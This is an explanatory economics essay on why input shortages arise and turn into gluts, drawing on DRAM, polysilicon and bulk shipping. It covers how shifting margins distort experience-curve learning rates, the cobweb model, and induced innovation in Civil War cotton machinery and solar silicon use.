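A large producer has more to lose from expanding than a small one, because extra supply lowers the price of everything it already sells. Suppose that chipmakers sell 100 units in total, and that adding 5 more lowers the price by 10%. If a company that sells 10 units adds those 5, its revenue rises by 35%. If a company that sells 45 units adds them, its revenue stays the same, leaving nothing extra to pay for the new plant. Samsung had roughly that 45% share in 2018. Each large producer can therefore have good reason to hold back, even if they never discuss it. A shortage should then last longer, and the glut that follows should be smaller.

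The 1980s are not a clean test of this, because one ministry oversaw most of the DRAM producers. At the height of production, output was about as concentrated as it would be among ten equal firms. By 2018, the industry was about as concentrated as one with three equal firms, and the producers had no common regulator.

The collapse of 2018–2019 counts against the claim that gluts become smaller. The price fell by 66% in 15 months, compared with 75% for the 64K chip in the slump of 1984–1985. Memory was normally getting cheaper much faster in the 1980s, so each slump left the price about 60% below the trend for its period. The comparison is rough because buyers in 1985 were already replacing the 64K chip with a newer one.

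Profits fit the claim better, at least in 2019. All three companies still made money that year, so much of the fall in price only reduced the exceptional margins of 2018. But from September 2021 to September 2023 the price fell by 68%, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung's chip division each lost billions of dollars in 2023, partly on flash memory. Samsung kept production high while its rivals cut theirs, and didn't announce its own cuts until April 2023. Even the company with the most to lose from low prices may accept them for a while if it expects them to hurt its competitors more.

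None of the three left the market, whereas the 1985 slump drove out most American producers. Prices began to rise again in late 2023, within months of Samsung's decision.

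## Does a higher price during a shortage mean a higher production cost?

A higher price during a shortage raises costs for the firms that buy the scarce input, but usually not for the supply chain as a whole. Most of the increase is extra profit for the input's suppliers, who may need no more labour, energy or equipment per kilogram than before. An experience curve based on prices therefore understates the rate of learning if it ends in a shortage, and overstates it if it ends in the following glut.

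### Why most experience curves use prices

In theory, the experience curve tracks cost, because practice helps a manufacturer use less labor and material per unit. But Samadi's 2018 review, *The experience curve theory and its application*, found that most studies of power technologies use market prices because they are easier to obtain. Nemet also used prices, since manufacturers keep their costs secret.

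Estimating a learning rate from prices instead of costs introduces an error only when sellers' percentage margins change. If sellers always add 10% to their costs, price and cost fall by the same percentage with each doubling of production, so the estimated learning rate is still correct.

Prices are still the better data for some purposes. As Nemet points out, anyone choosing between competing technologies faces their prices. But a forecaster who wants to know whether a technology is still improving needs data on its production cost.

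### The four phases of price and cost

The Boston Consulting Group, which popularised the experience curve in the late 1960s, described four phases in how a product's price typically moves relative to its cost. In the development phase, a firm sells a new product below cost to build a market. In the price umbrella phase, cost falls faster than price, so margins widen and even inefficient producers survive. The profits attract competitors until the shakeout phase, when price falls faster than cost and the weakest producers leave. In the stability phase, price and cost fall together and the margin is steady.

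A shortage followed by a glut looks much like a price umbrella followed by a shakeout, but the causes can differ. An umbrella can form because leading firms choose to keep their prices up, whereas in a shortage, buyers bid up the price of something that nobody can yet make more of. Shortages can happen in old industries as easily as in new ones, and they can affect a single stage of production, as happened with polysilicon.

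Solar power does not fit the first phase well, because Nemet found no support for the assumption that early module makers sold below cost. He considers margins of 30 to 50% in the early years a reasonable reading of the data. In 1974, modules for satellites cost 2.5 times as much per watt as modules for use on the ground, partly because they were of higher quality and partly because satellite builders could afford to pay more. By 1979, the share of modules used on the ground had risen from 4% to 64%. Nemet calculates that this shift accounts for $22 of the $28 per watt that his cost model left unexplained in the late 1970s. In an experience curve based on prices, all of it appears as learning.

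### Who made money in the solar shortage?

Polysilicon refiners sold most of their output under contract, at prices far below the spot price but well above those of 2003. They had kept their plants running in 2003, when the spot price was $28 a kilogram, so their running costs were probably no higher than that, though they may have risen later. *A Model of Competition in the Solar Panel Industry* (Pillai and McLaughlin, 2013) cites research that found demand was essential to the price swings of 2004 to 2009, but that production costs, including those of oil and gas, also contributed.

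The table therefore shows refiners' margins, as a share of the selling price, at production costs of $28 and $42 (50% higher).

| Year and type of sale | Price ($/kg) | Margin at a cost of $28 | Margin at a cost of $42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005, spot | 115 | 76% | 63% |
| 2006, contract | 45 | 38% | 7% |
| 2007, contract | 64 | 56% | 34% |
| 2008, contract (forecast) | 67 | 58% | 37% |
| 2008, spot | 360 | 92% | 88% |
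| 2009, spot | 80 | 65% | 48% |

These are rough estimates, and a refiner with a new plant also had to recover the cost of building it. Even with the higher production cost, refiners kept about a third of the contract price in 2007 and 2008. By 2007, higher contract prices had added $0.32 per watt to module makers' costs. If refiners' costs had not changed since 2003, all of that increase was profit for them.

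Module makers seem to have earned much less from the shortage. Reichelstein and Sahoo (2016), in *Relating Product Prices to Long-Run Marginal Cost*, used the quarterly accounts of ten module makers listed in the United States to estimate what they needed to charge between 2008 and 2013. Their measure is

long-run marginal cost = w + f + c·Δ

where w is the cost of materials and labour for one more watt, f is fixed running costs such as rent, c is the yearly cost of the equipment and buildings needed to produce it, and Δ is an adjustment for tax. The yearly cost c includes a 13% return for investors and allows for the fact that equipment was getting 24% cheaper each year.

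Module prices stayed close to this cost from 2008 to 2010. A gap opened in late 2008 and early 2009, but it was not statistically significant. Module makers as a group therefore earned roughly a normal return in 2008, when silicon was at its most expensive. The accounts do not cover 2005 to 2007, when margins may have been wider.

Modules sold below this cost during much of the later glut, but the cost was falling quickly, from $1.75 per watt in early 2011 to $0.82 at the end of 2013. Equipment and buildings made up about a fifth of the $0.82, so a manufacturer that already owned them could sell below full cost and still pay for materials and wages.

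### How competition changes the margin

Even without a shortage, a change in cost need not change the price by the same amount. Pillai and McLaughlin modelled 15 solar companies that make slightly different modules and compete by choosing how much to produce. In their model, a company's margin is

(p − c)/p = s/η + (1 − s)/ρ

where p is its price, c its cost per watt and s its market share. The other two terms measure how easily buyers switch: η between solar and other electricity, and ρ between brands of module. The easier it is to switch, the thinner the margin. With their main values of 5.5 and 10, a very small company has a margin of 10%, and one with 8% of the market has a margin of 10.7%.

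If the price of polysilicon fell from $59 to $15 per kilogram, module makers using 5.6 grams per watt would save about $0.25 per watt. In the model, the average module price would fall by only $0.17 per watt, from $1.21 to $1.04, or 14%. Part of the difference arises because First Solar, one of the largest companies, uses no polysilicon. Under other assumptions about how easily buyers switch, the price would fall by between 8.6% and 16%.

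The model is less suited to a shortage because it puts no limit on how much a company can produce. Its margins depend only on market shares and buyers' preferences, so in the model, full factories don't widen them. One possible reason module prices rose so little before 2008, according to Pillai and McLaughlin, is that cheaper Chinese manufacturers were gaining market share. That would have held down the average price even while each manufacturer's silicon bill was rising.

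### How a changing margin distorts the learning rate

Suppose a product's production cost starts at 100 and falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. Its makers initially charge 110. After three doublings, a shortage lets them charge 75% more than cost, and after four, a glut forces them to sell at 5% below cost.

| Doublings | True cost | Price | Price / cost | Learning rate from first and latest prices |
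|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 | 1.10 | – |
| 3 | 51.2 | 89.6 | 1.75 | 7% |
| 4 | 41.0 | 38.9 | 0.95 | 23% |

The real learning rate was 20% throughout. After the third doubling, an analyst who looked only at prices would conclude that the product was improving at a third of that rate. One doubling later, the analyst's estimate would be slightly too high, and it would be 57% if they used only the last two prices.

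The size of the error depends on how much the margin has changed and on how long the series is. If L is the true learning rate and m the ratio of price to cost, the rate measured over n doublings is

1 − (1 − L)·(m_end / m_start)^(1/n)

The same change in margin affects the measured rate less in a longer series because of the exponent 1/n. If the shortage in the example came after ten doublings instead of three, the measured rate would be 16%, and after twenty it would be 18%. A glut after ten doublings would give a measured rate of 21%.

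Solar module prices followed much the same pattern as the invented prices. Between 2005 and 2008, cumulative capacity more than tripled but the price in the research series ended where it started, so the learning rate was zero. The rate was 41% from 2008 to 2012 and 28% from 2005 to 2012. Even 28% is too high to use as a long-term rate, because the period ends in a glut.

### Published learning rates

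Researchers have obtained very different learning rates for solar power from different years. Nemet got 23% for 1975 to 2001, but 10% from more recent trends within that period. He also estimated that if margins fell from 30–50% in the early years to almost nothing by 2001, the learning rate would be 3 to 5 percentage points too high.

The formula above gives a similar answer. Prices fell by a factor of about 20 over Nemet's period. At 23% per doubling, that takes between eleven and twelve doublings. Removing a starting margin of 30% lowers the rate by about 2 percentage points, and removing a margin of 50% lowers it by about 5.

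Van Sark's *Accuracy of progress ratios* gives a progress ratio of 0.876 (a learning rate of 12.4%) for the price of complete solar systems in the Netherlands from 1992 to 2002. The table lists this rate alongside rates from other years.

| Years | What the rate describes | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–2001 | Module prices (Nemet) | 23% |
| Later trends in the same data | Module prices (Nemet) | 10% |
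| 1992–2002 | Dutch system prices (Van Sark) | 12.4% |
| 1979–2010 | Module prices (Reichelstein and Sahoo) | 20% |
| 2008–2013 | Module makers' manufacturing costs (Reichelstein and Sahoo) | 41.5% |
| 1975–2015 | Module prices (Samadi) | 22% |

The three series that cover 25 years or more differ by only a few points, and the widest differences come from shorter series. Margins are only one reason the figures differ. The Dutch figure includes installation and other parts of a system, which may improve at different rates.

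The 41.5% rate is the highest in the table, even though it is calculated from cost data. Those data exclude the module makers' margin but include any profit the refiners made. When silicon prices collapsed, module makers' costs fell partly because refiners were earning less.

### Adding the input's price to the regression

Researchers can try to separate learning from input prices by including both in one equation. In a simple version,

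ln P = a − b·ln x + d·ln q

where P is the price of a module, x is cumulative production and q is the price of silicon. The exponent b then measures how fast modules get cheaper at a constant silicon price. Yu, van Sark and Alsema (2011), in *Unraveling the photovoltaic technology learning curve by incorporation of input price changes*, used a fuller equation that also includes scale effects. They concluded that input prices belong in the equation, and that learning had continued even while module prices had stopped falling.

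Learning seems to have continued during the shortage, but rough estimates of its rate depend heavily on which silicon price the analyst uses. The average price of an American module was $3.17 per watt in 2003 and $3.37 in 2007. Subtracting the $0.32 that more expensive contract silicon had added leaves $3.05, which implies a learning rate of only 2%. If module makers had bought a quarter of their silicon at the average spot price, the extra cost would have been $0.92, leaving $2.45 and implying a learning rate of 12%. Adjusting for inflation would raise both rates.

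Reichelstein and Sahoo estimated a learning rate of 41.5% using all quarters from 2008 to 2013, and 38% using only the quarters in two periods when the silicon price was fairly steady. They then removed every cost reduction between those two periods, when silicon was getting much cheaper, and still got 26.5%. If cheaper silicon had been the only reason for falling costs, that last figure should have been indistinguishable from zero, but its standard error implies a range of roughly 17 to 35%.

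They prefer the 38% estimate because the lower one also discards improvements in module efficiency and silicon use from 2011. The choice is a matter of judgement because causes that move together are hard to separate, which Samadi describes as a general weakness of such equations. From 2008 to 2012, production rose almost every quarter while silicon became cheaper, so a regression has little basis for separating their effects. Solar firms also bought over 90% of all polysilicon by then, so their own growth helped to determine its price.

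Later research has nevertheless adopted the approach. *Quantifying the cost savings of global solar photovoltaic supply chains* (Helveston, He and Davidson, 2022) uses a learning model with material prices to estimate that global trade saved American solar installers $24 billion, with an uncertainty range of $19 to $31 billion.

### Building the cost from its parts

An engineering cost model avoids the regression altogether. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, calculated the cost of a module from physical quantities and input prices in 1980, 2001 and 2012. They divided it into silicon, other materials, and costs that depend on the size of the plant. The silicon part amounts to

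silicon cost per watt = (silicon price × grams per wafer) / (watts per wafer × yield)

where yield is the share of production that passes inspection.

Because all of these quantities changed at once, Kavlak and colleagues use a rule to divide the savings among them. They multiply the logarithm of the change in each quantity by an average of the silicon cost at the start and end of the period. From 1980 to 2001, silicon cost fell from $10.88 to $0.56 per watt, which gives an average of $3.48 by their method. The price of silicon fell from $126 to $36 per kilogram in 2015 dollars, and the logarithm of 36/126 is −1.25. Cheaper silicon therefore saved about $4.38 per watt, or 18% of the total fall in module cost. Using less silicon per wafer accounted for another 15%.

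The silicon price accounted for only 3% of the cost reduction from 2001 to 2012. The share is this small because the calculation compares only the first and last years, when polysilicon cost $36 and $26 per kilogram, and leaves out the shortage between them. Silicon could still have had a large effect on cost during those years. Doubling the 2001 price with nothing else changed would have raised the cost of a watt by $0.56, or 14%, but the calculation would not show that increase if the price had fallen back by 2012. Yearly data would show the shortage, though the model would still count refiners' profits as part of the cost of silicon.

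Estimates of why solar modules became cheaper depend on how researchers divide up the cost. Nemet attributed 12% of the fall between 1980 and 2001 to cheaper silicon and 43% to larger plants. For the same years, Kavlak and colleagues attributed only 8% to larger plants. Nemet assumed that plant size affects every cost, while Kavlak and colleagues assumed that it affects only costs other than materials. They also measured silicon per wafer instead of per watt. More efficient cells use less silicon per watt even if the amount in each wafer stays the same, so Nemet's method risked counting that saving twice, once as higher efficiency and once as lower silicon use.

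### Using a longer series with a stated error

A longer series averages over the shortage and other disturbances, on the assumption that years of unusually high and low prices cancel out, but it does not identify silicon's role. These years do seem to have cancelled out for solar, since the 22% rate for 1975 to 2015, which includes both the shortage and the glut, is close to the 20% rate for 1979 to 2010.

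Farmer and Lafond's approach also estimates how far off a forecast is likely to be. The yearly change in solar module prices typically deviates from its average by 15 percentage points. If these deviations were independent from year to year, ten years of data would give the average yearly fall with a standard error of 4.7 points, and forty years would reduce it to 2.4. The real uncertainty is larger, because a shortage keeps prices from falling at their usual rate for several years in a row.

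A small stated error can also give false confidence. Van Sark reports the Dutch progress ratio as 0.876 ± 0.010, but uses 0.794 to assess European cost targets, a difference of about eight times the stated error. The stated error measures only how closely the Dutch prices follow their own trend, not whether other years or products would give the same trend.

More seriously, a long price series can hide a lasting change in the rate of decline. The price of a gigabyte of hard disk storage fell by an average of about 36% a year between 1981 and 2022, but it fell more slowly after 2013. An analyst who relied on the average would have kept expecting prices to return to the earlier trend.

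## Why do shortages so often end in gluts?

Suppliers decide how much to build while prices are high, but their plants open years later, often all at once. The lithium price fell by about four fifths in the year after its 2022 peak, and polysilicon has gone from shortage to glut twice since 2004. The delay causes a glut only if investors are also unlucky, expect high prices to last longer than they do, or underestimate how much their rivals will build.

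### The cobweb model

Economists worked out the mechanism for farm products around 1930, and some call it the hog cycle. When pork is expensive, farmers breed more pigs, and the extra pigs reach the market together and lower the price. In *The Cobweb Theorem*, Ezekiel (1938) distinguished cases in which the swings persist, grow or shrink.

The simplest version has two equations:

P(t) = P* − b·(Q(t) − Q*)

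Q(t+1) = Q* + s·(P(t) − P*)

P is the price, Q is the quantity supplied, and P* and Q* are their normal values, at which nobody has a reason to change output. One extra unit of output lowers the price by b. For each dollar by which today's price exceeds the normal one, suppliers deliver s extra units one lead time later. Combining the equations gives

P(t+1) − P* = −b·s·(P(t) − P*)

Each period, the gap between the actual and the normal price changes sign and is multiplied by b·s. The swings shrink if b·s is below 1, stay the same size if it equals 1, and grow if it is above 1.

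Suppose the normal price is $100, normal output is 100 units and b is 2. In period 1 a fire cuts output to 85 units, so the price rises to $130. The table shows what happens next for three values of s.

| Period | Price if s = 0.35 (b·s = 0.7) | Price if s = 0.5 (b·s = 1) | Price if s = 0.6 (b·s = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $130 | $130 | $130 |
| 2 | $79 | $70 | $64 |
| 3 | $115 | $130 | $143 |
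| 4 | $90 | $70 | $48 |
| 5 | $107 | $130 | $162 |
| 6 | $95 | $70 | $25 |

In the middle column, suppliers plan 115 units when the price is $130, and those units then sell for $70 each. At $70 they plan 85 units, and the price returns to $130. The growing swings in the last column could not continue for long, because by period 8 the price would be below zero.

Near the normal price, b·s equals the elasticity of supply after one lead time divided by the elasticity of demand. Large swings are therefore most likely when buyers respond little to price, as they do when an input is a small part of a product's cost.

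The model assumes suppliers choose output afresh each period, as farmers do with a crop. But a polysilicon plant lasts for many years, and its owner will keep running it as long as the price covers its cash cost, the money needed to continue production. PV Tech's *Polysilicon reinvestment price levels, a moving target* (2015) put the cash cost of the best large plants at $15 to $20 per kilogram. The market price was about $20 and would have had to rise by 25 to 50% to justify building new plants. Between those two levels, efficient producers had little reason to close plants or build them, so a glut can last much longer in polysilicon than in pig farming.

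### Would investors with foresight build too much?

Suppliers in the cobweb model never learn that a high price today means a low price later. *The Quiddity of the Cobweb Theorem* (1967) argues that if the swings persist or grow, producers' losses exceed their extra profits over time, and these losses must eventually change how they respond. Real swings should therefore shrink more than the simple model predicts. Laboratory evidence supports this. In 1989 the economist C. P. Wellford ran twelve experimental markets, and prices moved towards their normal level even in markets where the model predicted growing swings, although they varied more in those markets.

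Suppliers with enough foresight would build only as much capacity as they expected to run at a normal profit. An unexpected rise in demand would still raise the price, and new plants would still lower it, but on average only to its normal level.

Even a careful forecast can fail over a long lead time, so bad luck can explain a single glut. Jeon (2017) describes container shipping companies that ordered many ships during the trade boom of the mid-2000s and received them after the 2008 financial crisis had weakened demand. But if forecasts were inaccurate but not biased, suppliers would build too little after a boom about as often as too much.

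Suppliers also cannot see all of their rivals' plans. *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2013) reports that many owners of bulk carriers, which transport ore, coal and grain, ordered ships during the slump of the early 1980s because they expected demand to recover. World trade did pick up in 1984, but so many owners had ordered ships that the new vessels kept charter rates, the price of hiring a ship, low until 1986.

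A third explanation is that investors overestimate how long current profits will last. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a record of what investors paid and earned over several cycles in one market.

### What ship prices show

Bulk shipping has such a record because owners often trade used ships. Greenwood and Hanson used monthly prices and charter rates from 1976 to 2011 to calculate what an investor would have earned by buying a five-year-old, mid-sized ship, hiring it out for a year and then selling it. A new ship arrives 18 to 36 months after it is ordered.

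In 2001 such a ship cost $14 million and earned $5,325 a day. By December 2007 it cost $89 million and earned $61,000 a day. Ships on order rose from less than 10% of the existing fleet in December 2001 to more than 75% in August 2008. By 2011, prices and charter rates had almost returned to their 2001 levels.

Ships bought during booms earned lower returns on average than ships bought during slumps. When ship earnings were one standard deviation higher, returns were 8.8 percentage points lower over the next year and 16.7 points lower over two years. High orders for new ships also predicted low returns. The expected one-year return above safe government bonds ranged from −43% to +16%, depending on conditions at the time of purchase. If buyers had correctly foreseen the new ships, average returns would have been about the same in booms and slumps.

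Buyers seem to have paid for ships as if high earnings would last, although earnings in one year had a correlation of only 0.2 with earnings a year later. Greenwood and Hanson estimated what ships would have been worth if buyers had accounted for how quickly earnings faded. These estimated values had a standard deviation of $2.4 million, compared with $14.9 million for actual prices.

They then fitted a model in which owners can misjudge both how rivals will respond and how long a rise in demand will last. In the version that fit best, owners anticipated only about half of their rivals' response, so if rivals were about to add 20 ships, each owner would plan for 10. Owners also acted as if 80% of a rise in demand would remain after a year, when the true figure was 68%. After three years, when the last of the new ships arrive, 31% of the rise would remain, but owners would have planned for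 51%. The cobweb model is the extreme case in which owners ignore their rivals' response completely, but much smaller mistakes were enough to produce the swings in ship prices.

Another possible explanation is that investors accept lower returns in a boom because they consider ships less risky then. Greenwood and Hanson cannot rule this out, but they found that earnings and prices became more volatile after booms, which should have made investors demand higher returns. Their results also held when they left out 2006 to 2010, so the findings did not depend only on the boom before 2008. The results may apply less well to industries such as memory chips, because hundreds of companies own bulk carriers, while three companies make nearly all DRAM and can watch one another's factories.

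### Polysilicon from 1981 to 2020

Between 1981 and 2004, the contract price of polysilicon took seven to eight years to rise from a low to a high and about as long to fall again, according to Bernreuter Research, so a full cycle lasted about 15 years. A new plant could take three years to build. In the simple cobweb model, each high would have come three years after the previous low, so the building delay probably explains only part of the interval. Chip makers still bought most polysilicon, and their demand had its own ups and downs.

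The next rise, during the first solar shortage, took only four years. It attracted so many new plants that in 2011 the industry made 255,000 tonnes of polysilicon, 25,000 more than buyers needed, according to CHEManager's *Leaner Polysilicon Industry Poised for Rebound* (2012). The surplus was only about 11% of demand, but the spot price fell by around 60% that year. More than 40 plants, most of them Chinese, closed between late 2010 and early 2013.

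In 2012 Bernreuter Research expected that a new polysilicon shortage could follow within three to four years, but it took about eight. According to Bernreuter's *Why the pork cycle has returned to the polysilicon market*, annual growth in solar installations slowed from an average of 59% between 2004 and 2011 to 20% between 2012 and 2019. Meanwhile, China put duties on imported polysilicon, and its own producers expanded.

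Some refiners deliberately built new plants during the glut. In 2018 the head of Daqo, a Chinese refiner, predicted that new low-cost plants would wipe out 200,000 tonnes of older capacity. The cobweb model does not account for such investment, because it assumes that nobody expands when prices are low.

### The second polysilicon cycle

In May 2018 the Chinese government capped subsidies for new solar installations. More than half of China's polysilicon makers stopped production, according to Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Price Trend* (2025), and a quarter never restarted. The pandemic then weakened demand further, and by June 2020 polysilicon cost $6.75 per kilogram, a record low.

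No new plants opened in 2020. That summer, an explosion and a flood temporarily shut down 68,000 tonnes of capacity, just as demand for solar power began to recover quickly. The price rose almost sixfold in about two years.

| Date | Polysilicon price ($/kg) |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | 6.75 |
| September 2020 | 12.45 |
| August 2022 | 39 |
| January 2023 | 22.70 |
| December 2023 | 7.72 |
| June 2025 | below 4.50 |
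| December 2025 | 6.88 |
| November 2026 (China only) | about 5.30 |

Forecasters predicted the next glut but got its date wrong. In December 2020 Bernreuter expected overcapacity in 2022 and a price below $8, according to PV Tech's *Polysilicon supply dynamics to remain volatile* (2020). The price instead peaked in 2022. A refiner who cancelled a plant because of that forecast would have missed two very profitable years, which may be one reason later warnings had little effect. Bernreuter Research's *News on demand* lists a 2021 warning that new Chinese projects, totalling more than a million tonnes of capacity, would bring oversupply again. Companies announced a few more projects in May and June 2023, after the price had crashed, according to pv magazine Australia (2024).

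The price of polysilicon fell by 66% during 2023 (Bernreuter Research, *Polysilicon price decline in 2023 vs. 2011*). By mid-2025 it was below most producers' cash costs (pv magazine India, *Polysilicon glut may reverse into shortage by 2028, says Bernreuter*, 2025). Tongwei, one of the largest Chinese refiners, had tried to undercut its smaller rivals, but many survived because they had state-owned or wealthy parent companies.

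In December 2024, 33 Chinese companies agreed to cut output, and leading refiners later set up a joint company to buy and close inefficient plants. But in January 2026 China's market regulator told the industry to stop coordinating production and prices, according to pv magazine's *Compliance premiums lift global polysilicon prices* (2026). The polysilicon price, which had been rising, fell by more than 13% between the start of the year and early March.

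By 24 November 2026, the price of polysilicon in China was 40.1 yuan per kilogram, according to pv magazine's *China polysilicon spot trading thins amid steep futures discounts* (2026). Without value added tax, that is about 35.5 yuan, or $5.30. One major producer had a cash cost of 33.95 yuan and a full cost of 43.46 yuan in late 2025, according to pv magazine's *China polysilicon prices fall over 13% year-to-date as below-cost selling persists* (2026). If its costs have not changed much, the November price covers its cash cost but not its full cost, so it loses money by producing but would lose more by stopping.

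Unsold polysilicon stocks exceeded 500,000 tonnes in October 2026. Chinese refiners made about 105,000 tonnes that month, according to pv magazine's *Outcome pending on polysilicon action* (2026), so the stocks equaled almost five months of production. Industry insiders said in March that stocks might not return to normal until 2028 to 2030. Bernreuter had warned in 2025 that too many closures could cause another shortage by 2028.

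### What happened to buyers with long contracts?

The long silicon contracts that module makers signed during the first solar shortage became a burden in the glut. In 2012, a buyer still paying the average 2007 contract price of $64 per kilogram paid $42 more than the average spot price. At 7.5 grams of silicon per watt, that buyer's modules cost about $0.32 per watt more to make than those of competitors who bought on the spot market, a difference of more than a quarter of the price of an American module.

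A buyer's advance payment gives the seller limited protection when prices collapse. Suppose a refiner holds a $10 million advance from a buyer who must still take 1,000 tonnes at $64 a kilogram, and the spot price is $22. Honoring the contract would cost the buyer $42 million more than buying on the spot market, while breaking it would cost the $10 million plus any damages a court awards. If the buyer is bankrupt, it may never pay those damages.

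Refiners therefore had reason to accept a lower price, and the leading ones renegotiated from late 2011. Some disputes went to court, and Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon PDF Articles* collects decisions in cases between the American refiner Hemlock and its customers. Refiners also had idle capacity despite their contracts. Wacker used only 66% of its German polysilicon capacity in the last quarter of 2012, and the South Korean refiner OCI was using 40% of its capacity by the end of the year. Wafer makers that needed cash also sold their silicon stocks on the spot market, which pushed the price down further.

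Similar disputes may be starting. One market participant said in September 2026 that monthly deliveries under long-term contracts for polysilicon made outside China could become harder to fulfil after November, according to pv magazine's *Global polysilicon prices hold steady as China price gains meet buyer resistance* (2026). Companies were considering legal action to enforce the contracts.

### When does no glut follow?

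A glut is less likely if suppliers build little during the shortage. Charter rates for bulk carriers peaked in early 1990, but owners ordered few ships, and rates fell only modestly in the economic slowdown that followed. But strong earnings from 1993 to 1995 led owners to order many ships, which helped push the market into a slump in 1996.

Suppliers also have less reason to overbuild when a shortage comes from lost capacity, as it did after the 2011 floods in Thailand.

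Fast-growing demand can absorb a surplus if suppliers stop building. When demand grows 20% a year and capacity stays the same, a surplus of 10% disappears in about six months. But growth can also encourage them to build more. Solar installations grew by 158% in 2010 and lifted the polysilicon spot price from about $55 to $80 by November, even though many new plants had opened. The high price reassured small Chinese refiners, but it collapsed the following year.

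Short lead times should also make gluts less likely, because suppliers can see the effect of their rivals' new plants before committing to more of their own. Gluts can still happen when there are only a few large suppliers, as in memory, where prices fell by two thirds in 2018 and 2019.

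## Does scarcity make industries use less of the scarce input?

Manufacturers learn to use less of a scarce input, but they would often have used less anyway. Solar firms needed a quarter as much silicon per watt in 2023 as in 2006, and most of that saving came after the first silicon shortage ended. Replacing the input is riskier. Almost half of the companies that started making a cheaper, less pure silicon during the shortage had disappeared by the end of 2010.

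In *Distribution and Economic Progress*, a chapter of his 1932 book on wages, the economist John Hicks argued that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention", directed at using less of whatever has become expensive. Economists call this induced innovation. Hicks also described how, without any new invention, buyers can shift to products that contain less of the expensive input, and manufacturers can adopt known methods that were unprofitable at the old price.

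Firms also differ in how far they move away from the input. A solar manufacturer short of purified silicon could use less of it by slicing thinner wafers, replace it with a less pure grade, or switch to modules made from another material. Once the shortage ends and silicon is cheap again, thinner wafers still save some money, but a replacement has to compete with silicon at its normal price, often when silicon suppliers have just built new plants.

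### Cotton machinery during the American Civil War

In 1860 the United States supplied 77% of Britain's raw cotton and India 17%. From 1861 a naval blockade cut off much of the American supply, and British mills' output fell by as much as half. The mills turned to Indian cotton, which had shorter fibres, more dirt and small seeds that were hard to remove.

Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, tested whether inventors responded to the cotton shortage during the American Civil War. He counted British patents from 1855 to 1876 in 22 categories of machinery for preparing and spinning fibre. Three categories covered the main difficulties with Indian cotton: removing seeds, opening compressed fibres and cleaning out dirt. Their share of the patents rose from 4–6% before the war to over 15% during it, peaked in 1863 and was back at 6% by 1867. During the war, these three categories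 had about three times as many patents as Hanlon would have expected from the pattern in the other 19.

Because only three categories were affected, the result could have been due to chance. Hanlon repeated the calculation for all 1,540 possible sets of three categories, and practically none showed an effect as large. A much stricter test gave a 4.4% probability that chance alone would produce such a result.

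The new machines also seem to have reduced the waste of Indian cotton. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22% of their Indian cotton in 1862, compared with 9.6% of other cotton. By 1866–1868, they wasted 15.5 to 17.9% of their Indian cotton, while waste from other cotton had not fallen. Inventors had made the substitute more useful rather than finding ways to use less American cotton.

Inventors designed machines for Indian cotton, which made mills willing to pay more for it. India's share of imports reached 74% in 1862, and this abundance at first made Indian cotton cheaper relative to American cotton, but by 1863 the relative price was back at its pre-war level. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton had also become more abundant relative to American cotton, but inventors had not designed machines for them, and their relative prices stayed low. Hanlon cannot rule out that engineers improved the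 machines simply through experience building them, rather than because the improvements had become profitable.

### Energy prices and patents

The oil crises of the 1970s allow a similar test over a longer period. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to estimate how energy prices affected inventions that save energy or supply it in new ways. In solar energy, inventors applied for 10 patents in 1972 and 218 in 1975.

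According to Popp's *Lessons From Patents* (2003), a lasting 1% rise in energy prices eventually raised an energy technology's share of all successful American patent applications by 0.354%. A lasting doubling of prices would raise that share by about 28%. Popp used shares so that a general rise in patenting would not look like a response to energy prices.

The full response takes time because inventors base their expectations on several years of prices. In Popp's model, each year's price counts 0.829 times as much as the next year's, so about 17% of the response comes in the first year, 43% within three years and 61% within five. If a shortage doubled a price for only three years, the share of patents would rise by about 11%, compared with 28% if the price stayed doubled.

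During a longer shortage, inventors can also run out of easy ideas. Patents in most of the energy technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp found that other inventors were less likely to cite later energy patents, which suggests that each new discovery left them less to build on.

He also estimated how much the patents reduced energy use in 13 energy-intensive industries. New inventions accounted for about a third of the change in energy use after a price rise. The rest came from changes possible with existing technology, such as replacing some energy with other inputs.

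### Did the shortage make solar firms save silicon?

Hicks's book distinguished "autonomous" inventions, which would have come along without any change in prices, from "induced" ones (The Spectator, 1933). Hanlon could use the 19 other kinds of machine to estimate how many autonomous inventions to expect. Solar firms offer no such comparison, because all of them faced a silicon shortage while their industry was growing quickly and building new factories.

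The amount of silicon in a watt of solar cells depends on wafer thickness, sawing losses and efficiency, the share of sunlight the cell turns into electricity. If nothing else goes to waste,

grams per watt = 2.33 × (w + k) / (0.1 × η)

where w is the thickness of the wafer in centimetres, k is the thickness of silicon that the saw turns to dust, and η is the cell's efficiency. The 2.33 is the weight of a cubic centimetre of silicon, and 0.1 is the standard sunlight in watts per square centimetre. A wafer 0.02 centimetres thick with an equal sawing loss and 15% efficiency needs 6.2 grams per watt. Halving the sawing loss reduces that to 4.7 grams, and raising efficiency to 20% reduces it further to 3.5.

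Higher cell efficiency reduces the glass, frames and labour needed per watt as well as the silicon, so manufacturers would want it even if silicon were free. Thinner saw wire mainly saves silicon, so its value depends more on the silicon price.

The next table shows how quickly silicon use fell. The 1975 and 2001 figures are Nemet's. The 2010 figure is calculated from Bernreuter Research's *Silicon Consumption to Drop to 3.6 Grams per Watt by 2020* (2017), which describes 3.6 grams as half the 2010 level. The 2023 figure is calculated from Bernreuter Research's comparison with 2006.

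| Year | Silicon per watt (grams) | Average yearly fall since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 30 | – |
| 2001 | 18 | 2% |
| 2003 | 14 | 12% |
| 2006 | about 10 | 11% |
| 2010 | about 7.2 | 8% |
| 2016 | 4.8 | 7% |
| 2023 | about 2.5 | 9% |

From 2003 to 2010, silicon use fell by about 9% a year, barely faster than the 8% a year from 2010 to 2023. If 8% was the normal rate, silicon use would have fallen to 7.9 grams by 2010 without the shortage, so the shortage explains only about a tenth of the saving between 2003 and 2010. But if the normal rate was the 2% a year seen before 2001, the shortage explains almost three quarters of the saving.

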